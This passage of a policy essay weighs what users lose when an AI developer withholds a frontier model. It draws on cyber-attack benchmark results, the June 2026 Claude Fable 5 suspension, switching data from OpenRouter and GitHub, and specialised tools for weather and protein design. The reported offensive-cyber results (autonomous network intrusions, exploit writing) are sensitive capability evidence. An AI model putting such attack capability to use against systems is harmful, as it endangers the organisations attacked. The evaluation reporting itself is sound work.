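OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the test results that AISI published on 30 April. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4 per cent of expert-level security tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The next-best models were GPT-5.4, at 52.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 48.6 per cent.

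AISI also ran both models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Because GPT-5.5 was on general sale, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped the extra caution. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected.

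These results suggest a lag of about two weeks, which would mean that anyone who wanted Mythos Preview for security work had lost almost nothing, but AISI had tested an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, one more than in the first reports. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

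Ten attempts per model is a small sample. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would split those successes at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is some further evidence of a difference in ability, but AISI's simulations alone don't establish how large that difference was.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Epoch said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had looked equal because some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, and because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the tests. The same was true of AISI's longest tasks, where Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five.

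When Epoch included newer and harder benchmarks, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in security ability since early 2025 (90 per cent interval, 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is uncertain.

These figures are distances from a trend line and measure the lag between the two companies only indirectly. Because both models came out in April, subtracting one figure from the other gives a rough estimate of the gap, about four months of ordinary progress. By that estimate, OpenAI would have caught up around August, sooner than Graham's earliest date but much later than the first test results suggested.

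Later results roughly fit that estimate. In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and it scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can reproduce known flaws. Mythos 5, Anthropic's successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8 per cent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*. This is weak evidence because CyberGym is another test that Epoch considers essentially saturated.

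A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), released in July and updated in August, is more informative. By then four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the most capable succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. So on this one test, public models matched the newer Mythos Preview within about four months. Some of the four may have been Anthropic's own, since it released Claude Fable 5 in June (though US export controls forced it to suspend the model for some weeks), but the public's loss is the same whichever company supplied the substitute.

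Open-weight models had not caught up by then. The same assessment covered Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. On 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that let an attacker run any code. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once.

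### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The four-month estimate mostly describes how soon other models can develop exploits, since nearly all of Epoch's benchmarks test that skill. An exploit is a working method of attack based on a flaw. Defenders also need to find the flaws, and existing models were already good at that.

Epoch cites the security start-up AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that somebody else has found is probably easier than searching a large program for one, so this result doesn't show that the small models match Mythos Preview. But many people can share the search, each running a cheap model on a different part of the code.

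The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. According to Epoch, this is because those tools had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, links to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well but needed more help from the person prompting it. That need for help is a real drawback, especially for organisations without security staff. Independent tests by the companies Semgrep and Graphistry suggest that GLM-5.2 can also compete on some kinds of flaw detection, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests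 the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026).

Earlier models could rarely write an exploit that ran an attacker's own code, but Mythos Preview often could, even with little information about the flaw. This helps defenders as well as attackers, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and engineers waste less time on false alarms. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the companies that tried the model, reported that it could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

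A defender who could not use Mythos Preview therefore lost little benefit in finding flaws and more in checking and ranking them. The loss in checking and ranking lasted until a rival model could write exploits as well, and perhaps longer. OpenAI strictly limited what the public version of GPT-5.5 would do in this area and offered a less restricted version only to vetted defenders. A small company in neither developer's access programme could not use GPT-5.5 at the level AISI had measured.

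### What restricted access still delivered

Many of the people best placed to use Mythos Preview had access to it from the first day. Anthropic provided up to $100m in usage credits and gave $4m to open-source security groups. A patched browser or operating system also benefits everyone who uses it, including people who never had access to the model.

Epoch found that serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

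It is unclear how much of this was due to Mythos Preview. The credits paid for far more scanning than usual, and Epoch thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. If so, the organisations left out of the programme needed scanning funds more than access to Mythos Preview, and grants to use public models would have made up for much of what they lost.

The loss to ordinary users is harder to assess. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so people might also have wanted it for programming or research, and security tests don't measure the loss of those uses. But Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. If Anthropic would not have done so even without the safety concerns, ordinary users lost nothing because of the safeguard.

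### Discoveries that anyone can use

A model's discoveries can also benefit people who never use the model. Suppose two companies' internal models could prove the same theorem within weeks of each other. If either company held back its proof, the other would supply one, so the withheld proof would be almost completely replaceable.

Theorems, however, are a special case, because once one company publishes a proof, everybody can use it, and a second proof adds comparatively little. In the earlier formula, this means everyone can switch without losing anything. But a company that needs its own accounts checked gains nothing when a rival's model checks someone else's.

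Two companies are also most likely to try the same problem when it is famous. A rival might never attempt an obscure question in materials science, for example, that perhaps only one company's customers would think to ask. But a developer can withhold a model from general use and still publish the discoveries made with it, so the public loses less benefit even if no rival makes the same discoveries.

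### When equal scores mean equal usefulness

A model that matches another on short tasks can still trail it on long ones. On AISI's short security tasks, V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a longer test, V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was two months older than Opus 4.5 and had never been among the leading models in security. A defender who replaced Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro would have lost little on short tasks but much more on long ones, and a calculation based only on the short tasks would have missed the larger loss.

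One likely reason is that long projects magnify small differences in reliability. If a project has 70 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 49 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time succeeds in 24 per cent. The two models would score almost the same on a test of single steps. The effect is usually weaker in practice because real agents can correct some of their mistakes.

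A weaker model's low price can partly make up for its lower capability. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost $1.19 with V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so a user could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell which attempts worked.

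Scores don't translate directly into benefit. Suppose an expert marker gives one model's reports 80 per cent and another's 60. The second model might be nearly as useful as the first to someone who only needs a rough draft. Someone who needs finished work would find neither good enough, and so would lose little if the better model were withheld.

Safeguards can also make a rival's model less useful than its score suggests. In their joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 with its safeguards on, Claude Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks.

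A single index score also cannot show differences between users, such as the programmers and radiologists in the earlier example. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Artificial Analysis likewise says its index may not apply directly to every use.

Equal scores are therefore good evidence of equal usefulness when the test resembles the work and neither model is near the maximum score. For short, routine tasks, a developer in late 2026 would struggle to argue that a six-month delay sets its users back six months. The argument is stronger for whole projects, and equal scores on a general index do not refute it. The developer could settle much of the question by testing its unreleased model and its rivals' public ones on a sample of its customers' real work, with the models' normal safeguards on. Outsiders cannot do this without access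 to the unreleased model, which is a practical reason to leave the burden of proof on the developer, as the gross disproportion test does.

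## Whether users can and do switch

A rival's model can match a withheld one on every test and still be useless to someone who cannot adopt it. Switching takes time and money, but the worked example of a six-month delay assumed that 80 per cent of users could switch instantly and for free. The best evidence comes from programmers, who lost a leading model overnight in June 2026 and carried on at about the same pace, mostly with an older model from the same company. There is much less evidence about hospitals, banks and other organisations that cannot change supplier so easily.

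### What gets in the way

Price is often the smallest obstacle to switching, because many substitutes are cheaper than the model they replace. *Quantitative Analysis*, a post on a personal website, puts the price of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at a tenth of that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Developers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 uses 16,000, so it saves users less money than its price per token suggests.

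Integration work is harder to avoid. A company that has built software around one model has to test the replacement on its own tasks and adjust its code and instructions. Much of this work is the same no matter how heavily the company uses the model. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, argue that heavy users recover the cost of switching within weeks and that light users may never do so.

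In the worked example, a user who switches to the rival in month 2 gets 14 more units over the rest of the delay than one who stays on the older model. A user who would lose 15 units in making the switch does better to wait. The formula left out this loss for users who do switch. If each of them loses 1 unit in switching, the average loss rises from 12.8 units to 13.6.

Data rules can block a switch altogether. A hospital that may send patient records only to approved suppliers has to wait for its lawyers and security staff to approve a new one, which could take longer than the developer holds back its model. The hospital could run an open-weight model on its own machines, but it would need the hardware and would have to accept a model several months behind the best.

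Some people could not have used the withheld model even if it had been released. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, list China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the countries where ChatGPT was unavailable. People in countries a company does not serve lose nothing directly when it delays a model, so a calculation of forgone benefit should leave them out.

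Rivals also need enough computing capacity to serve the users who switch. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, suggests that capacity limits may stop any one company from capturing the market. Google, for example, first offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers in a free version with tight usage limits. A shutdown strains rivals more than a delayed release does, because during a delay everyone's current model keeps running and people can switch gradually.

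### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government placed it under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Willison (2026), who was running a script to test his connection, lost access at 9:59 pm. Anthropic kept its older models available throughout and restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

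The government acted over a security risk that Anthropic disputed, but for users the effect was much like Anthropic withdrawing the model. A sudden loss of access is also easier to study than a launch. *Beyond Code* (2025) points out that early adopters choose to use a new model and may be unusually skilled, whereas a shutdown affects all users at once.

The strongest study of the suspension, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), uses public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer there proposes a change as a "pull request", and someone with authority over the project accepts, or "merges", it. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can label its work with the model's name, which let Hua identify the model used.

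Hua compared 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 per cent of the first group's Claude-signed pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9 per cent named Fable 5 and 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. These developers stopped using Fable 5 within a day of the order.

Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, and Fable 5 scored 80.0. Access to Fable 5 made little measurable difference to the developers' work. After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, Hua found that the share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The 95 per cent interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero.

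Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already merged about 93 per cent of their pull requests within a week, so the measure had little room to improve. In a sample Hua checked, authors merged 95 per cent of the pull requests themselves, so a merge mostly shows that the developer considered the work finished. It does not show how good the code was or how long it took.

Hua also could not see whether users switched to rivals' models. The share of the Fable 5 users' pull requests with any Claude signature fell from 16.5 per cent in the release days to 6.7 per cent during the suspension, the same as before the release. Some of that work may have gone to other companies' tools. But these users' total output, whatever tools they used, did not fall below its level before the release. Each developer opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and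 5.2 afterwards. Hua had no reliable comparison group for this count, so it is only suggestive.

Five other model upgrades in 2026 gave a similar result. Among 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model, the share of pull requests merged within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The number merged per week, which has no upper limit, rose by 2.4 per cent across six upgrades (interval −4.9 to +10.2 per cent). Hua cites an experiment with assigned tasks in which each year of model progress cut the time people needed by about 8 per cent. At that rate, half a year would save about 4 per cent, an effect too small for Hua's data to rule out.

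Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model can already do. If so, the gap between the new model and the old one, M − O in the formula, is small for everyday programming, and these users lose little from a delay even without a rival model. However, Opus 4.8 was an unusually good fallback because it was only twelve days older than Fable 5, judging by the dates of their technical reports. Users would lose much more if the developer's last release were a year old. The average could also hide a few people with problems only Fable 5 could solve.

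In the two weeks after access to Fable 5 returned, only 26.9 per cent of the same developers' signed pull requests named it, compared with 82.3 per cent at launch. Anthropic let subscribers spend at most half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, and after that they had to buy credits. Some of the drop may reflect fading novelty or missing model names. But the drop is still a reason to calculate the benefit of a release from how much people would use the model at its actual price and limits, which may be far less than they would use it if it were free.

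### Where the traffic went

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models and can switch between them by changing one line of code. *Quantitative Analysis* compares companies' shares of OpenRouter's traffic, measured in tokens, over four weeks of June 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 late in the second week. Some of the shares were as follows.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
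|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

The figures don't firmly support the post's conclusion that GLM took most of the 3.1 points Anthropic lost between the second week and the fourth. If that conclusion is right, an open-weight model was the main substitute for Fable 5.

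Anthropic's 20.7 per cent share was a launch peak, and its share fell by only 1.5 points from the week before the release. Total traffic grew by about a third over the month, so Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens in the first week of June to roughly 5.6 trillion in the last. DeepSeek's share fell by 6.8 points and Google's by 3.2, so GLM probably took more traffic from them than from Anthropic.

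The zeros for GLM also look wrong, because the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. The post's daily figures show that the previous model, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 per cent of the total. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 2 per cent to about 7 per cent.

GLM-5.2 appeared in the same few days as the suspension, so their effects are hard to separate. The newsletter TLDR AI (2026) listed the model on 15 June, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates its announcement to Tuesday 16 June. The daily figures suggest that the launch, rather than the suspension, raised GLM's traffic, which was below its usual level on the Saturday, Sunday and Monday after Fable 5 disappeared and jumped on the Tuesday. People who had just lost Fable 5 also had little reason to rush to GLM, since Opus 4.8 still ranked above GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks of long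 programming tasks, according to *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai).

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, calls them a representative cross-section of developers and users. But Zhang and colleagues found that the data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. They describe the remaining buyers as the most sensitive to price and capability. The research firm Sacra estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models account for more than half of the marketplace's use.

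Even a perfect record of traffic would not measure benefit, because a user who sends twice as many tokens to a weaker model may be repeating failed attempts. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so few companies could have built anything that depended on it. The suspension shows how easily people can return to what they were using the week before. People waiting for a delayed release are in the same position, but the suspension is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer withdrew a model that customers had relied on for a year.

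### How long switching takes

Fradkin studied three model launches on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of comparable models from rivals did not visibly change. Most people who adopted the new model had apparently been using its predecessor. If Anthropic had held it back, they would probably have kept using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rivals would have replaced little of the lost benefit in the first few weeks.

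In Fradkin's OpenRouter data, two Google models gained users without visibly drawing them from any competitor. When a launch creates new use, existing models were presumably too weak or too expensive for those tasks, so those users would lose most of the new model's benefit if it were withheld. The evidence is descriptive, though, and OpenRouter was growing quickly at the time.

Over longer periods, rivals matter much more. Zhang and colleagues tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A year after launch, the typical leading model still on sale had lost 91 per cent of its share of traffic. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the original developer's newer models took between a tenth and a third. Records from 277 applications show that the applications themselves were replacing old models with new ones.

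The move takes weeks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 88 per cent of the remaining adjustment is still to come after each week, so the part completed after t weeks is

1 − 0.88^t

Half of the adjustment takes about five and a half weeks. At that pace, only about 29 per cent of any move to rivals would have been complete when the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 ended, compared with 96 per cent after six months.

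To include this switching delay in the worked example, suppose the 80 per cent of users who can switch start moving when the rival's model appears in month 2, at the pace Zhang and colleagues measured, and get its later improvements automatically. The forgone benefit rises from 12.8 units to about 15.9, which is still below the limit of 20, so the developer must still accept the six-month delay. If the rival's model arrived two months late, the forgone benefit would rise to about 21.5 and the developer could refuse, whereas with instant switching it would still have to accept.

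How quickly users switch depends on the work. A leading model's share of traffic halves in nine weeks in programming, 22 weeks in legal work and 29 weeks in role-play, but does not fall at all in translation. Users who switch slowly do not always lose the most benefit. Zhang and colleagues also find that programmers' choices depend most on capability, so people in the slower fields may stay with an old model because a better one would not help them much.

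Many programmers also use applications that are already connected to several suppliers, which makes it easy to move work from one to another. Fradkin found that users of the same application, such as the coding tool Cline or Roo Code, relied on a mix of models. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with carefully tested systems to switch more slowly than the buyers they observed, but they had no data on those companies.

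### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

An earlier natural experiment came from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the GitHub activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain. Their data covered more than 36,000 people over the four working days before the ban took effect and the four after.

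On an average day, about 23 per cent of these programmers produced some output. The ban changed that share by 0.6 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But Italians' daily chance of closing an "issue", meaning a reported bug or task, fell by 0.45 percentage points from a base of about 1.4 per cent. Less experienced programmers became more productive, and for the first two working days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something.

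The overall effect may have been small because users had good substitutes. The code-writing tool GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT didn't help much with programming in 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, so novices who lost access may have wasted less time on its mistakes.

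Many Italians also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. Neither tool gives access to a model that its developer has not released, and people in 2026 use AI for far more of their work than they did during the ban, so the Italian result is weak evidence that they would cope with a withheld model.

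### Attachment to one model

Some users don't want a substitute, even one that scores higher. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. Some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a replacement for a therapist, and they called its successors cold. Drawing on research into the loss of AI companions, the paper interprets the protest as a form of grief rather than a considered judgement that the new model was less capable.

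*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 social media posts about the replacement of GPT-4o. In 402 of them (27 per cent), users expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Others complained that they had lost the work they put into learning its quirks and building routines around its answers. In comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user had "cried all morning", while an English-speaking user found the new model better at some tasks and worse at others. These studies can't show how common such reactions were among all users, because people who post about losing a favourite model are not a random sample.

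Users' attachment to a model has a different effect when a developer delays a new model than when it retires an old one. Nobody is attached to a model they have never used, and a delay may keep the model they already like in service for longer. But attached users are less likely to try a rival's model, so they gain less from competition while they wait. Someone who mainly wants the old model's companionship loses almost nothing from the delay, but the loss is larger for someone who needs the new model's abilities and has spent months fitting their work to one company's products.

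### Who loses most

People lose the most when they have work that the new model can do and the old one cannot, and they can't switch to a rival before the delay ends. A hospital research team with a hard problem and only one approved supplier would be an example. A small business whose software depends on one company's model is in a similar position if it uses too little AI to justify the cost of switching. Each such business may lose only a modest amount, but together they could lose a lot.

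Programmers who buy models through a marketplace lose much less, particularly if the developer's previous model is recent. Most of the evidence on switching comes from these programmers, so the 80 per cent in the worked example is more believable for them than for a developer's whole customer base. A developer with many large corporate customers could reasonably use a lower figure. It should be able to support that figure from its own records by checking how many of those customers already pay for a rival's model and how long the others took to approve their last new supplier.

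## Benefits that specialised AI tools can supply

A hospital that cannot change its supplier of general models may still be able to buy a specialised tool, which only has to match the withheld model at one job. Specialised tools already deliver the benefit in weather forecasting without a chatbot. They can also do so in protein design if someone knows how to run them, but they mostly cannot in software and mathematics.

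### Substitutes and complements

Two products are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. Suppose a general model alone gives a laboratory 10 units of benefit, a specialised tool alone gives it 8, and the two together give it 11. The tool is a substitute for the model, and a laboratory with both that loses the model drops from 11 units to 8.

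Suppose instead that the model alone gives 2 units of benefit, the tool alone gives 4, and the two together give 12, perhaps because the model can run the tool for people who don't know how. The tool is then a complement to the model, and the laboratory loses 8 units if it loses the model. Counting only what the model does on its own would overstate the loss in the first case (10 instead of 3) and understate it in the second (2 instead of 8).

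The loss of 8 assumes that no other general model can run the tool. If the laboratory's older model can run it well enough to give 10 units, the loss is 2.

### Hurricane forecasts

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a *Nature* paper on a model that predicts a tropical storm's path, strength and wind pattern. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the earlier rate of progress, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

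The model, which is not a language model, starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It predicts what comes next from patterns in weather records going back to 1940 and in data on past storms, according to *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) by the Miami television station Local 10. If OpenAI or Anthropic held back its next general model, forecasters would still have the extra day of warning, so no forecasting benefit would be lost. Google DeepMind has also published the weather model's code and weights.

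The model has kept its lead in live use. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, it beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the official ones, and a blend of several models predicted strength better than either.

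Forecasters still improve on the specialised model's raw output. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model's predicted path shifted back and forth from one run to the next, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Officials deciding whether to order an evacuation need that steadiness. A general model might help forecasters write or translate their warnings, but an older general model could do that too.

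Google DeepMind's hurricane model itself would be harder to replace. In 2025 the European Centre's own AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but it predicted their strength no better than a simple no-skill baseline. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix from August 2026. In tests on the 2025 season it cut the error in strength to a third, Local 10 reports, but it does not yet cover the sets of many parallel forecasts that professionals prefer. If Google DeepMind had withheld its model, forecasters would have lost little accuracy on storms' paths and more on their strength.

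### Protein design

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose folded shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold, a specialised tool from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes nearly as accurately as experiments do. By 2022, before ChatGPT was released, its public database gave biologists more than 200 million predictions.

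A common goal in protein design is to make a "binder", a small protein that attaches to a chosen target and can be a first step towards a drug. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented binders that the company's general models had designed by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional structures, then specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) attached to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets.

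The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent reported in 2023 for RFdiffusion, a specialised tool. At those rates, a laboratory wanting ten working binders would have to test about 92 of GPT-6.2's designs or 53 of RFdiffusion's. The comparison is rough because, as OpenAI says, hit rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen designs beforehand and on what they count as binding. Still, it gives a laboratory that already uses RFdiffusion little reason to think it would lose binders if OpenAI withheld GPT-6.2. The laboratory could not, however, request features in ordinary language, such as a set number of spiral sections, which OpenAI says its models follow almost perfectly.

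Anthropic's experiment used general models in a different role, to run open-source design tools. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two Claude models the names of 16 target proteins, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to running a design project. The models chose where on each target the designed proteins should attach, installed and ran the tools, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs. On the 15 targets that gave usable results, 354 of 1,320 designs (27 per cent) worked.

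Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that Claude's contribution was to coordinate tools that protein designers already use every day, and that this opens the work to people who are not experts. The tools did the designing, and an expert could have run them without Claude, so for an expert they are close to a substitute for the model. For a chemist who has never designed a protein, the tools are a complement to the model and may be worth very little without one to run them.

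Results for one target, RBX1, give some idea of how much the coordination helps. Of 245 new designs from an open competition, 9 bound to RBX1, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Part of Claude's advantage may come from the guide and its reading list, which included reports on earlier design competitions.

Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, produced roughly 85 per cent as many working binders as Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic withheld. Each model had 48 hours to work on the same set of targets and produced 390 usable designs. About 104 of Mythos Preview's designs worked (26.7 per cent), compared with about 88 of Opus 4.8's (22.6 per cent). Claude's success therefore does not show that the public needed Anthropic's most capable model. Each model made only one such run, and a gap of that size could be chance.

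Cost also limits who would lose out if the model were held back. Horsman estimates that a run on the full set of targets takes 12,500 hours on H100 chips, and that the laboratory tests probably cost more than $100,000. An organisation that can afford this could probably hire a protein designer for the project instead.

General models may yet overtake specialised ones. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 per cent of its designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for the specialised model RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid in little-studied proteins better than any of the open specialised models in the test.

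OpenAI accepts that its models still trail specialised ones at predicting whole structures, which is a harder task. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang disputes that general models are making tools like AlphaFold obsolete, and attributes the general models' success at folding to memory. A developer in late 2026 could therefore claim little benefit from its model for structure prediction, but its claim for design may be stronger in a year.

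### Software and mathematics

Programmers have used specialised tools for decades. Compilers translate code, and other programs search it for known kinds of mistake. Each does one step reliably, but none can take a customer's complaint, find the cause in a large program, write a fix and test it.

Many AI coding tools depend on a general model. Codex, which powered the first version of GitHub Copilot in 2021, was a descendant of OpenAI's general model GPT-3, trained further on code. GPT-5.5-Cyber is the security version of the general model GPT-5.5, so it could not have replaced that model if OpenAI had never finished it. Applications such as Cline complement the models they connect to and do little without one.

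OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for office work such as filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing data and testing websites. Separate products exist for most of these jobs, but someone has to move the work between them. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model uses ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

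If OpenAI had held back GPT-6 Astra, its users' best fallback would have been another general model. Going by these scores, GPT-6 Astra finishes about twice as many tasks per hour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Losing that speed is a large loss for someone who waits for each result, but the 7-point gap in success rate matters more to someone who leaves the model running overnight.

Specialised systems led general models in mathematics for a while. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. At the next year's contest, a version of Google's general model Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit, working from the ordinary text. General models have since worked on research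 problems.

Specialised software is still better than general AI models at checking proofs. Lean, a proof checker, can confirm every step of a proof written in its language, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It complements general models, because automatic checking becomes more valuable when machines write proofs quickly. A mathematician who lost access to one company's model would still have Lean, but would need another model or a lot more time to find the proof. The public could lose much less, since a rival's model may prove the same theorem within weeks.

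### Tools that began as general models

A specialised tool can also be built from a general model. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a model for protein engineering, from a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o, then trained it on protein data and used it with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences. Without GPT-4o, OpenAI would have needed a different starting point for this tool.

A calculation that lists GPT-4b micro as a substitute for GPT-4o would therefore count a benefit that may not have existed without GPT-4o. The problem is smaller when a developer finishes a model and only delays its release, because its own staff can still build tools from it. Outside toolmakers cannot use the unreleased model, but they can start from open-weight models or models already on sale. For them, the delay mostly means that next year's tools arrive later or work less well.

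### The case for relying on specialised tools

The engineer Eric Drexler made the broadest case for specialised AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that AI companies would do better to think of AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task. Developing new AI is also a set of tasks, so services could automate it too. The collection could eventually do anything people asked of it, including building any service it lacked. People would get the benefits of very capable AI without the most dangerous kind of agent, a single system that pursues its own long-term goals.

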